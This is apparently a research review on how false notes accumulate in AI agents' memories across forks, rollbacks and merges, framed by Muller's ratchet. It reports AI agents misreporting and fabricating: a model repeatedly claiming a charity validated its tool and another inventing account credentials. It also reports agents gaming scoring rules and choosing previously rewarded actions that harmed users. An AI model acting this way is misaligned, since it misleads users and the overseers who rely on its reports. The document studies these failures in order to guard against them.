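Many of AgingBench's revision failures are less serious than that. Systems that keep every version usually still have the current value, but the search fails to return it. With Naive RAG in the 200-session runs, GPT-6 Luna named the current value 96 per cent of the time when a fact had taken 10 values, but only 53 per cent when it had taken 20. In the case of the two banks, a search returned ten passages, which would not have had room for twenty versions. These are crowded-out facts, and a system that sorted its results by date might recover them.

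When an agent changes models, its memory carries over unchanged, but the new model's later updates lose facts faster or slower than the old model's would have. In Haigh's model, the swap changes the mutation rate, U, without adding a mutation. A developer who moves each fork to a newer model would change U at every generation. Each AgingBench test made one swap in one memory, so the results do not show what a series of swaps would do.

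### Lasting false beliefs in the AI Village

Planted facts make measurement possible, but they are simpler than what working agents write down. The AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, provides a messier record from working agents. Its agents run on models from several companies. Each has a computer, a memory file and access to a group chat, and they pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), an agent takes up to about 40 actions, adds to its memory and starts a new session. It rewrites the memory only when the file exceeds its maximum length. The project does not fork its agents, and each model has one continuing memory.

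Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly blamed its own misclicks on software bugs. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that it logged these supposed bugs in its memory during a contest to run online shops, and came to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. The project's director later told it that most of the problems were its own mistakes. According to AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Gemini recorded the correction in its memory in sweeping terms, calling its earlier ideas "flawed constructs", but asked for help with "game-breaking bugs" at a later chess tournament. In 2026, AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts, it published a manifesto about an adversary in the system, and other agents persuaded it to change its mind in nine minutes.

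This may be an error that persisted after it was corrected, but the model's weights also stayed the same, and they may produce the same suspicion whenever a click fails. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the pattern too. Forking could settle the question by starting one agent with the old memory and another with an empty one, then having both use the same awkward software.

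An agent can repeat a false claim even when its memory also contains a correct account. The charity Heifer International politely declined to use a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the reply was "social proof" of the tool's value. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* shows that Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both this claim and its own accurate record of the rejection. Over dozens of emails, Opus still went on to say that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

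Shortening a memory can also turn an honest note into a false one. OpenAI's o3 often invented placeholder data, such as a name and password for a Twitter account, when it could not find real data. Tekofsky suspects that compressing the memory later removed the information that the data was made up. This is plausible, but Tekofsky gives no counts to support it.

Outside correction may fail for social reasons. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a game in which the agents voted out Claude Code after a technical fault disrupted its play. An administrator confirmed the fault, but one agent still recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

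Agents sometimes fail even when their notes are correct. Claude Opus 4.7 sent duplicate messages despite having a correct rule in its memory for avoiding them. AI Digest quotes the model's own diagnosis that "rules in memory don't run themselves".

Tekofsky calls such events existence proofs, and they show only that false beliefs can persist in an agent's notes. The error rate is unknown because nobody has counted how many false notes there were, how long they lasted or how many the agents corrected. People are also more likely to write up memorable failures than quiet corrections. Agents from late 2025 were more truthful than those from the spring, and by the end of the year GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's fabrications.

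### Why instruction files grow

Software repositories provide firmer numbers, though only for a memory's length and not its accuracy. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The instructions came from CLAUDE.md and equivalent files, which both people and agents edit. On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226 per cent over its lifetime. The median file had 39 instructions in its last recorded version.

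Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding an instruction is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why someone added it. A maintainer who doesn't know this would have to test the file with instructions removed. Removing them one at a time is not enough, because two instructions may cover the same requirement, and each then seems unnecessary while the other remains. A full check of 39 instructions would require testing every combination, which is about 550 billion versions of the file.

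If maintainers forget the reasons for instructions, they should be less likely to delete old instructions than new ones, and they were. In the fitted model, the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for an instruction halves about every three commits (saved changes to the repository), and 74.5 per cent of instructions are never deleted individually. Suppose maintainers add five instructions per commit. If each existing instruction had a constant 2 per cent chance of deletion at each commit, the file would level off at 250 instructions. If three-quarters of all instructions are never deleted, the file keeps growing by nearly four instructions per commit for as long as work continues.

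The field data are correlational, and a similar pattern could arise if useful instructions were kept and poor ones were deleted early. Chakrabarti tested one version of that explanation, that instructions were deleted because they were outdated, and found that it fitted badly. Older instructions should then have been deleted more often, but they were deleted less often. Many instructions could still have been outdated, since maintainers may have left stale ones in place.

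Chakrabarti calls the pattern a ratchet, but it differs from Muller's because the quantity that rises is file length, which can fall sharply. Commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file accounted for 67.2 per cent of all disappearances. In 52 files with enough history to compare, the first such rewrite cut the median length by 73 per cent. Growth then resumed at 4.8 per cent per commit, compared with 2.8 per cent before the rewrite.

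A longer file does not necessarily contain a higher proportion of errors. If one instruction in twelve is wrong throughout, a file that grows from 12 to 39 instructions goes from one wrong instruction to about three. The repository study did not check whether any instruction was false. In a separate experiment, models maintained a list of instructions for 15 rounds using only reports of what had gone wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's lists ended at 1.7 times the length of a known reference set, and Claude Opus 5's at 6.7 times. Yet work done with Haiku's lists met 41 per cent of the task requirements and work done with Opus's met 45 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

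A growing file can still do harm by burying useful instructions among unnecessary ones, but cutting it back may remove instructions that agents need. In 11 repositories, maintainers' rewrites reduced the average file from 111 instructions to 27. The share of tested requirements that agents met then fell from 42.1 per cent to 37.5 per cent, as scored by two judge models. If the deleted text had been mostly wrong, the score should have risen.

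## Whether selection among forks and restored snapshots stop the decline

Most of the declines described so far happened in single memories that had no competing copies and were never restored to an earlier version. A developer can make several forks and discard the worse ones, or keep snapshots and return to an earlier one. How much either helps depends on how closely the forks resemble the population in Muller's argument.

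### The ratchet's conditions, one by one

| Condition | Does a family of forks meet it? |
|---|---|
| Numbers are finite | Yes. Every fork costs money to run and test. |
| Offspring inherit the harm | Yes, for whatever the fork copies. |
| Errors are rarely reversed | Only in part. Agents and developers can correct notes, and a snapshot can bring back an old memory. |
| Lines exchange nothing | Yes by default, if each clone has its own notes. Developers can choose to merge memories. |
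| Chance affects who reproduces | Yes, if developers pick forks at random or rely on noisy tests. |

Inheritance can be more stubborn than in a genome, because what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction can bring a deleted note back.

Chance can spread one ancestor's errors widely. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent inherits a mutated copy of an existing agent's prompt, so every agent can be traced to a founder. Without selection, the most successful founder's descendants still made up an average of 32 per cent of the final agents. That share was 47 per cent with selection for accuracy and 93 per cent with selection on token use. A mistake in a founder's prompt could therefore reach a third of such a population by luck, or nearly all of it if the founder did well on the measure used for selection.

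### Choosing the best of several forks

Suppose the shop's developers make N forks of one parent, let each work for a generation, and use only the best as the next parent. Each fork gains a random number of new errors with mean U, as in Haigh's model, and for now the developers can count errors perfectly. A fork gains none with probability e^(−U), so the probability that all N forks gain at least one is

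(1 − e^(−U))^N.

The minimum load rises only in that case.

| Mean new errors per fork | 1 fork | 3 forks | 10 forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0.5 | 39% | 6% | 0.009% |
| U = 1 | 63% | 25% | 1% |
| U = 3 | 95% | 86% | 60% |

If each fork gains an average of U = 0.5 new errors per generation, five forks keep the risk that all of them gain an error below 1 per cent. At U = 3, this takes 91 forks. Ten forks still slow the decline at U = 3, with the lowest load rising by about 0.7 errors per generation on average, compared with 3 for a single fork. The harm done by each error, s, does not affect these results, because a perfect selector rejects a fork with one trivial error as reliably as a fork with a disastrous one.

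Developers can also reduce U, the average number of new errors per fork between selections, by selecting more often. Suppose each update adds 0.05 errors on average. If ten forks each make 60 updates before the developers select one, U is 3 and the risk that every fork has gained an error is 60 per cent. If the developers select after every 10 updates, U is 0.5 and the risk of this happening in any of the six rounds is about 0.05 per cent. The forks make 600 updates in total either way, and the only extra work is five more rounds of testing.

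These figures assume that forks make their mistakes independently. Forks of one parent share its weights and may do similar work, so they will sometimes make the same mistake. In the puzzle experiments on repeated rewriting, for example, the agent failed on the same 11 puzzles in all ten runs. If mistakes common to every fork account for 0.1 of the 0.5 expected errors, the risk is at least 9.5 per cent a generation, however many forks there are.

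### When the tests are noisy

In practice, developers have to judge forks by their test scores. Suppose a mistaken note lowers agent B's true success rate to 47 per cent, while its sibling C succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If each attempts 50 independent tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so C scores higher only about 62 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. To detect the gap with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developers would need about 4,400 tasks for each fork.

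Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested common methods for selecting text that agents use. They tried each of 100 candidate skills, which are written instructions for an agent, several times on 11 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They showed a selector one attempt per task and used the remaining attempts to measure the skill's true quality. The selector picked the better of two skills 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Judge models that read the full log of each attempt picked the better skill 45 to 49 per cent of the time.

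Having more candidates did not help. A perfect selector choosing from fewer than five skills did better than any real selector choosing from all 100. If developers used tests this weak to choose among forks, ten forks would protect a lineage no better than one, and the lineage's load would rise by U each generation.

Zeng and colleagues also re-evaluated every version produced in 16 runs of two evolution methods. Using one attempt per task, the runs had recorded gains that grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 percentage points. The re-evaluation used eight fresh attempts per task and found changes ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2 points. Separate runs of the same method diverged in true quality, with the standard deviation reaching roughly 2 to 5 points. These results come from one benchmark, and tests would more easily detect a note with a large effect.

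When selection is noisy, testing more candidates can do harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse a system that adopts a change whenever it scores better than the current version. Suppose every proposed change lowers true success by one point, and test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single candidate has a 42 per cent chance of appearing to be an improvement, so the system loses 0.42 points per generation on average. With four independent candidates, the chance that at least one appears better rises to 89 per cent, and the average loss rises to 0.89 points. The system's records show every adopted change as a gain. Hu and Tang compare this to nearly neutral mutations, whose effects are too small for selection to act on reliably.

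In experiments where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals after the first rewrite were improvements. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Quality declined in some exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones, so the evidence is stronger for false reports of progress than for actual decline.

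Choosing the wrong version also spoils later comparisons, since every new candidate has to beat it. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of research agents, calls this "champion pollution". Its safeguard is to measure the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs of the same program. A second run must confirm any improvement smaller than twice that value.

### Errors the tests cannot see

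Even when a test is exact, selection can act only on the errors it covers. Suppose each generation adds U = 0.5 errors on average, and the tests reveal one in five. Selection can hold down the visible errors, which arrive at 0.1 per generation, but it has no effect on the other 0.4, because the fork with the best score has as many hidden errors, on average, as any other. After 30 generations the lineage has gained 12 hidden errors on average, whether the developers test 10 forks per generation or 10,000.

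A frequent fault can also have little effect on a score. *VERSE* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly edits an agent's harness, the software around the model. One edit, meant to rescue runs that stopped early, caused an error in 13 of 50 validation runs, but the number of tasks solved fell only from 20 to 19.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* provides the clearest demonstration that selection protects only what it acts on. In it, Arend Hintze evolved very small models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, rather than notes. In one set of experiments, Hintze added different content to the text genomes of three lineages. At each step, a program continued with the fittest child and discarded the parent, even if every child was worse than the parent.

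One genome contained a controller, a string of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Selection acted on the controller, which was perfect by step 107. A second genome contained 100 facts that selection ignored. After 300 steps, 26 of its lines had changed and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, down from all 100. A third contained a story that the models copied but never used. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

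Damage also reached code that the lineages needed for reproduction. In the controller lineage, a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, but this didn't affect selection, which depended only on the controller. At step 97, the code that varied the controller lost the ability to write three of its twelve letters. By analogy, if developers choose forks by their coding results, selection doesn't protect notes about customers' preferences, just as it didn't protect the facts and the story.

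In another experiment, the models passed on their weights directly, with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers started at 50 per cent accuracy and stalled at 57 to 60 per cent. Meanwhile, fewer and fewer models could reproduce, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Hintze identifies this as mutational meltdown. The experiment shows that selection can fail to save a population of replicators, but random changes to weights are weak evidence of how often agents write false notes.

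Twelve of the populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a change had commented out the line of code that altered the weights, so every copy was exact. These models took over because none of their offspring were broken, but they could no longer improve.

The equivalent among agents would be a fork that stops writing notes. It would gain no new errors, so selection against errors would favour it, but it would also learn nothing. The editing program in *VERSE* showed a similar tendency when it had no tool for checking its drafts. It attempted less and less, and finally discarded its edits.

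### When a false note helps a fork get copied

A fork's fitness is its expected number of successor forks, and a false note can raise it. Suppose the shop's developers rank forks by how many tasks they finish in a day. A fork that ignores failing integration tests because of a false note calling them flaky finishes more tasks than a fork that investigates them, so the note gives it an advantage until customers complain about their refunds.

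Having more forks then makes the problem worse. If each fork has a 5 per cent chance of writing such a note in a generation, the chance that at least one of ten forks writes one is 40 per cent, and the developers will choose that fork. In genetic terms the note is a beneficial mutation, so Muller's ratchet, which concerns harmful mutations, doesn't describe its spread.

Selecting on a poor measure of success can wipe out a population. In an early population in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze selected for speed of replication alone. A mutant that was very fast because it barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

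Scoring rules reward similar shortcuts in agents. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for evolved prompts, skills and memories. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark, they added a single sentence to the original instructions, stating the rule that seemed most responsible for the gain. This recovered a median of 90 per cent of the gain, typically by exploiting a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

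Agents can also learn such shortcuts from their own records. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them. In one example, past refunds had earned high ratings, and the agent offered a refund to a customer who had not asked for one. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had previously succeeded but harmed the user or the business.

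Every record in such a history can be true, since the refunds did earn high ratings. The mistake is to treat a high rating as the goal. The researchers chose the histories to encourage this mistake, so the 60 per cent figure does not show how often it happens in ordinary use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later tested 11 models in the same four fields and again found more harmful behaviour once agents accumulated memories of success.

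### Deciding which notes to keep

Developers can also apply selection to individual notes before they enter a memory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes any policy for keeping or rejecting notes as a selection regime. It distinguishes four regimes but does not rank them.

| Regime | What decides | What it favours | Typical failure |
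|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | Nothing | Whatever the agent happens to write | False notes persist |
| Constitutional or hybrid | Automated checks against principles that people wrote | Notes that fit the principles | Gaps in the principles |
| Automatic | Tests or scores | Notes that improve the score | Gaming of the score |
| Human-ratified | A person or a review process | Notes the reviewer judges sound | Delay and reviewer bias |

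The test-based selection among forks discussed above is automatic, so it favours measurable performance, whether or not the notes are true. A human reviewer might reject the note about flaky tests for lack of evidence, but would need to understand the tests and have time to read every proposed note.

Cuadros and colleagues studied one multi-agent system, without a comparison group. Before they introduced review, three plausible but false entries remained in an automatic memory until an audit found them. After they introduced it, an agent still fabricated an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the incident and approved a rule that agents should abstain in such cases.

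*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on one task was 19.1 points lower when it was given memories of a user's preferences. Adding a step that judged which memories to admit recovered the loss. Removing all memory, however, reduced accuracy on a personalisation task to 1 per cent.

Screening can reduce U itself. If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of mistaken notes, U falls from 3 to 0.6. With ten forks and perfect selection among them, this drop cuts the per-generation risk of a rise in the minimum load from 60 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

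### What a snapshot changes

In Haigh's model, every parent dies after one generation, so nothing can restore the least-loaded class once it disappears. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025) describes clicks in the tournament version of the ratchet as repeated extinctions of the ancestry with the lowest load. A developer with snapshots can restart an extinct ancestry. If the developer keeps every snapshot, the lowest load among them can't rise unless notes that were true become outdated.

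With perfect tests, developers could therefore stop the ratchet entirely by returning to the parent whenever all N forks have gained an error. Each return would discard that round's work, including whatever the forks learned. With U = 3 and ten forks, 60 per cent of rounds would fail, so producing one clean generation would take 2.5 rounds on average, compared with about 20 for a single fork. In the *VERSE* run without a checking tool, no later version beat the initial harness on validation, so the procedure went back to it and the run ended with no improvement.

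Noisy tests weaken this protection, because a damaged fork may appear better than its parent. Hu and Tang suggest that a version whose score was inflated by luck may also lead the system to reject later versions that are better, though their experiments do not isolate this effect. They found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate could still be wrong by about 6 points.

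Restoring an earlier memory works better than telling an agent to disregard recent events. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) stores a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. In one test, agents saw a long series of conversations and then had to answer questions as if the later ones had not happened. Llama 3.1 8B's answers scored 2.3 per cent for overlap with the correct ones when it kept the full memory and was told to disregard the later conversations, and 36.1 per cent when the memory was rolled back.

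Existing products have more limited undo features. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier revision of a single memory, and Google's agent development kit can rewind a session but not the memory shared between sessions.

### A worked rollback

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's developers keep a snapshot after every update. At update 39, agent A's memory holds 19 correct notes and one mistaken note. The false entry about flaky tests is added at update 40. By update 100, agent B has inherited the memory and added to it, and the memory holds 39 correct notes and six mistaken ones: the flaky-tests note, three notes that descend from it and two unrelated errors. Two notes that were correct at update 39 have since gone out of date, and the agents have replaced them.

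| Action at update 100 | Correct notes | Mistaken notes | Flaky-tests note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 39 | 6 | Present |
| Restore update 39 | 17 | 3 | Gone |
| Restore update 60 by mistake | 24 | 4 | Present |
| Delete the note and its three descendants | 39 | 2 | Gone |

Restoring update 39 removes the false note and everything that followed from it, but it also loses 22 correct notes and brings back the two outdated notes. The number of mistaken notes falls from six to three, but their share rises from 13 to 15 per cent. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that stale information can be worse than none. A rollback makes most sense soon after an error, or when one update has destroyed much of the memory. For example, after the merge that reduced 50 notes to one in the ALFWorld run, going back one update would have recovered all 50.

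Restoring update 60 is the worst choice in the table, because it loses 15 correct notes and keeps the false one. To avoid this, the developers need to know when the error arrived. They can find the date with a text search if they know the note's wording. If they know only that the agent has become less reliable, they have to test old snapshots. They can search 100 snapshots in about seven comparisons by halving the range each time, but each comparison may need thousands of tasks if the decline is only a few points. There may be no single date to find if the error developed over several rewrites.

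Someone must also notice the error. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered facts in the working memories of agents that had been doing well. When the software had already cleared the conversation a fact came from, the agent never recovered, because it had nothing to check the fact against. A Hermes-type clone may be in the same position with every note it inherits.

Even when developers know which error to undo, the software may choose the wrong snapshot. ChronoMem accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request to undo the update about a particular event. Its first choice was the right version for 20.5 per cent of requests on one benchmark and 33.4 per cent on another, according to the paper's results tables (the text gives 39.4 per cent for the second). Developers can avoid this problem by giving a version number. After a rollback, ChronoMem also drops every later version from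 its history, so a wrong choice does more damage.

The method in the last row of the table keeps the most correct notes, but it requires a record of which notes came from which. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use such a record to trace the claims, actions and later notes that relied on a faulty note. Their method keeps those with independent support, undoes the rest, and repeats only the steps that affect the answer. In 150 constructed cases, it corrected the answer in 85.3 per cent and preserved every sound memory. A judge model that repaired the memory more broadly corrected the answer in 77.3 per cent.

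The original failure recurred in 26.6 per cent of cases with the targeted method and 12.1 per cent with the broader one. Both figures apply only when someone has already identified the faulty note. The failure can also recur after a full rollback, because the restored agent A has the same weights. If the shop's test database still starts slowly, the agent will meet the same failures and may write the same note again.

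A rollback restores the agent's memory but does not undo its actions. If agent B has already sent refunds and the restored memory has no record of them, it may send them again. *Always-On Agents* warns of such repeated payments, and of restored agents using permissions withdrawn after the snapshot. Of the 435 works it surveyed, only 27 describe any way to roll back.

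## Combining memories from different forks

Selection and snapshots remove an error by discarding the whole memory that contains it, including whatever else the agent had learned. Recombination can remove the error and keep the rest. In *Metastability between the clicks of the Müller ratchet*, Mariani, Pardoux and Velleret (2022) draw the same contrast for organisms. An asexual population loses a harmful mutation only when every lineage carrying it dies out, whereas sexual parents can have offspring that lack the mutation but keep the lineage's other changes.

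### Why recombination stops the ratchet

Take two parents, one with a harmful mutations and the other with b different ones, all far enough apart in the genome to pass on independently (geneticists call them unlinked). An offspring receives each part of its genome from one parent or the other at random, so it has an even chance of avoiding each mutation. The probability that it avoids all of them is

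(1/2)^(a+b).

If each parent has one mutation, a quarter of the offspring have none, half have one and a quarter have both. The offspring with none restore a class that the population may have lost. A clonal population has no comparable way to restore that class, although new mutations can always refill the class with the most mutations, as *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* points out.

Offspring with no mutations quickly become rare as the parents' mutations increase. When each parent has ten mutations, only about one offspring in a million has none, but 41 per cent have fewer than either parent.

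Recombination doesn't lower the average mutation load, because parents with a and b mutations have offspring with (a + b)/2 on average. It gives some offspring fewer mutations and others more, and selection then has to favour those with fewer. It also cannot remove a mutation that both parents carry in every copy of the gene.

### How much recombination organisms need

A little recombination can be enough to stop Muller's ratchet. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller’s Ratchet* simulates bacteria with 100 genome segments, any of which a bacterium may replace with the matching segment from a dead cell. In populations of 100,000 to a million, about one replacement per 100 bacteria per generation stopped a slow ratchet, and about one per ten bacteria stopped a fast one.

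This worked even though dead cells carry more harmful mutations than living ones and the average replacement therefore made a genome slightly worse. But a few replacements turned a second-best genome into one of the best. As long as this happens about once per generation, the class of genomes with the fewest harmful mutations cannot be permanently lost.

Colnaghi, Lane and Pomiankowski (2020) found in *Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* that the benefit of exchanging short stretches of DNA fell quickly as genomes grew. Large genomes stayed free of accumulated mutations only when each exchange covered about a fifth of the genome and one individual in ten made an exchange each generation.

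Some plants reproduce mostly by cloning but occasionally by sex. Hodač, Klatt and colleagues (2019), in *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation*, genotyped 107 offspring of three buttercups and found seven recombinants, an average of about 6 per cent per mother. They also modelled a harmful mutation that every plant carries but that intact copies of the gene mask, since these plants have six sets of chromosomes. In their model, recombination at this rate cleared the mutation in 138 to 246 generations, depending on the strength of selection, but their formula gives those times for a rate of 5 per cent and about 113 to 202 generations for 6 per cent. The rate is uncertain because one of the three mothers had no recombinant offspring.

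Experiments on φ6, the virus in which Lin Chao had demonstrated the decline, also tested the remedy. The φ6 genome has three segments, and two viruses that infect the same cell can produce offspring with segments from both. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) reports that this exchange reversed Muller's ratchet in early experiments. *Microbe Profile* adds that two low-fitness viruses can have offspring fitter than either.

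Exchange is most useful in populations of intermediate size. In simulations of segmented viruses, *Heterogeneity in viral populations increases the rate of deleterious mutation accumulation* found that very large populations gained little because their ratchet hardly moved even without exchange, and very small ones because selection could not act on individual mutations. With U = 1 and s = 0.2, exchange is useful in populations of about 5 to 740 viruses.

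Recombination also fails when harmful mutations are very mild and very frequent. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* simulated a billion gut bacteria in which recombination was 500 times as likely as mutation to repair a damaged letter of DNA, ten times the highest ratio estimated for real bacteria. Fitness still declined, because the repaired genomes had too small an advantage to spread before new mutations arrived.

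### Merging notes

A program that merges two forks' notes can read them, whereas genetic recombination shuffles genes without regard to what they do. In a hypothetical case, agent A's memory has 10 correct notes and one false one, the note about flaky tests, when the shop's developers fork it into B and C. Each fork then adds 12 correct notes and two false ones, and none of the new notes appear in both forks.

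| How the developers merge B and C | Correct notes | False notes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep B and discard C | 22 | 3 |
| Keep every note | 34 | 5 |
| Keep only notes that both forks have | 10 | 1 |
| Keep each new note with probability one half | 22 on average | 3 on average |
| Keep new notes that pass a check | 31.6 on average | 1.8 on average |

The check in the last row accepts 90 per cent of correct notes and 20 per cent of false ones. Drawing notes at random, as in genetic recombination, gives the same averages as keeping one fork. One random merger in 16 would contain none of the four new errors, but the developers would have to identify it.

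The note about flaky tests, which both forks inherited, survives in every row.

Each gene in one parent has a counterpart in the other, so offspring that don't inherit a damaged copy get an intact one instead. Notes are harder to compare because a note in one fork often has no counterpart in the other. Comparing B with C exposes B's wrong port number for the staging server only if C has recorded a port number too. If C has never used that server, the lack of a port number in its notes is no evidence against B's.

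The program can merge the files by copying whole entries, which keeps their wording intact. If it instead asks a model to write one new text from two old ones, this adds another round of rewriting, with the losses already described.

### Voting among forks

When several forks have notes on the same question, the developers can keep the majority answer. Suppose each of three forks has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two forks are wrong or all three are:

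3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The error rate falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent, and five forks would reduce it to 0.9 per cent. A wrong majority would be even rarer if the forks could be wrong in different ways, because two mistaken forks might not agree.

A majority vote among forks cannot remove an error they all inherited from their common ancestor. If 4 per cent of all notes are false because of agent A's mistakes, and later independent errors bring each fork's total to 10 per cent, a vote among three forks leaves 5.1 per cent wrong, and adding more forks cannot bring that below 4 per cent.

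A vote can even replace a correct note with a false one. Agents D and E are forks of B and inherited its wrong port number. If C has the right number, the wrong one wins a vote among C, D and E by two to one. To avoid this, the developers would have to count separate observations rather than copies, which requires a record of where each note came from.

Errors that forks make after they separate are not fully independent either, because forks with identical weights tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in the same way. If the model attributes a test that fails and later passes to flakiness 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three forks will do so 78 per cent of the time. Voting makes the model's most common interpretation even more common, so it reduces errors only on questions that the model usually gets right.

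In a simple model of how correlated errors make combining the forks' memories less useful, each fork is wrong 10 per cent of the time. On a fraction ρ of questions, all the forks are right or wrong together, and on the rest they err independently.

| Correlation, ρ | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of very many wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2% |
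| 0.5 | 6.4% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, two more forks improve the result by only one percentage point. Giving the forks different work, or running some of them on a different model, might lower the correlation. An experimenter could measure the correlation by planting some false notes before a split and others after it, then counting how many of each survive the vote.

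Rewarding agreement over many generations is riskier than taking a single vote. It guarantees that the agents will converge, but not that their answer will be good. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* simulates 60 agents evolving for 80 generations. When selection scored them on agreement with one another instead of true performance, they converged on a confident but wrong consensus.

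### Contradictions and lost combinations

Merged memories may contradict each other. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a shared-memory system that resolves a conflict when an agent writes to the memory and marks the status of each item. Later readers see the outcome and do not have to resolve the conflict again, but if the outcome is wrong, they all receive the error.

*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a memory with separate entries for a team and its individual members. When a team entry conflicts with an individual's, the system treats the team's as authoritative and revises the individual's. If the team's memory listed the integration tests as flaky, a rule like this could overwrite the correct note from the one fork that had discovered the slow database.

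Sometimes nothing in memory can settle a conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on such conflicts within one user's memory. It scores whether an agent notices the conflict, reasons about its source, expresses suitable confidence, seeks clarification and stays faithful to what the memory contains. The agents were weakest at seeking clarification. An agent merging forks' notes may have the same weakness. If two forks recorded different port numbers, for example, it may pick one when it could try both.

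A merger can also separate notes that work only together. For example, B may have moved the test database to a new port and recorded the port and a new start command, while C kept the old port and command. A merger that takes the port from B and the command from C produces a combination that has never worked, although each note was correct in its own memory. Geneticists call such dependence between genes epistasis, and Singhal and colleagues list the break-up of good combinations as a general disadvantage of sexual reproduction.

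In the simulations in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, blind recombination did badly when traits depended on one another, but producing many candidate offspring and keeping the one that scored best on an external test restored the benefit of recombination. This suggests that developers could build several merged memories and test each one, although noisy tests would limit how well they could choose among them.

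### When one fork's error reaches them all

Merging can spread one fork's error to every other fork. If ten forks have each added one false note, and developers pool all the notes and give the result to every fork without checking them, each fork goes from one new false note to ten. A check that catches 80 per cent of the false notes still leaves each fork with two, and it must catch 90 per cent to keep the number from rising. The forks also gain each other's correct notes, so the share of false notes may still fall.

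Agents that join a group later can be affected too, since they can inherit its shared memory, according to *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry.

Once every fork has the same merged memory, no fork has a clean version of an erroneous entry from which to correct it. If forks keep their memories separate and consult each other's when needed, a clean version can remain available. The bacterial simulations in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller’s Ratchet* support this. When the ratchet was fast and exchange frequent, a population divided into 16 nearly isolated groups with a common pool of DNA accumulated mutations more slowly than a fully mixed population of the same total size. Different groups lost different genes, so an intact copy usually survived in one of them.

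Sharing can also reward competitors that depend on others. Singhal and colleagues describe φ6 populations that evolved for 250 generations with about five viruses per host cell. They became fitter under those conditions but did badly when each virus infected a cell alone. One virus from these populations did well only when it shared a cell with others, apparently by exploiting them. A fork could similarly write no notes and rely on everyone else's. It would score well in the group, but a successor forked from it would have little to work with on its own.

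### Outside data as immigration

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, by Giorgio Gilestro of Imperial College London, is mainly about models that learn from other models or combine their weights. It reproduces an irreversible loss of knowledge, but Gilestro states that it does not model the mutational mechanism of Muller's ratchet. Its results are therefore more relevant to lost knowledge than to accumulated falsehoods.

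In Gilestro's inheritance model, knowledge consists of items with different frequencies, and each successor learns from n samples of its predecessor's output. Adding m samples of verified real data in each generation has the same effect as immigration into an isolated population. Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two random samples are different items. When m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data.

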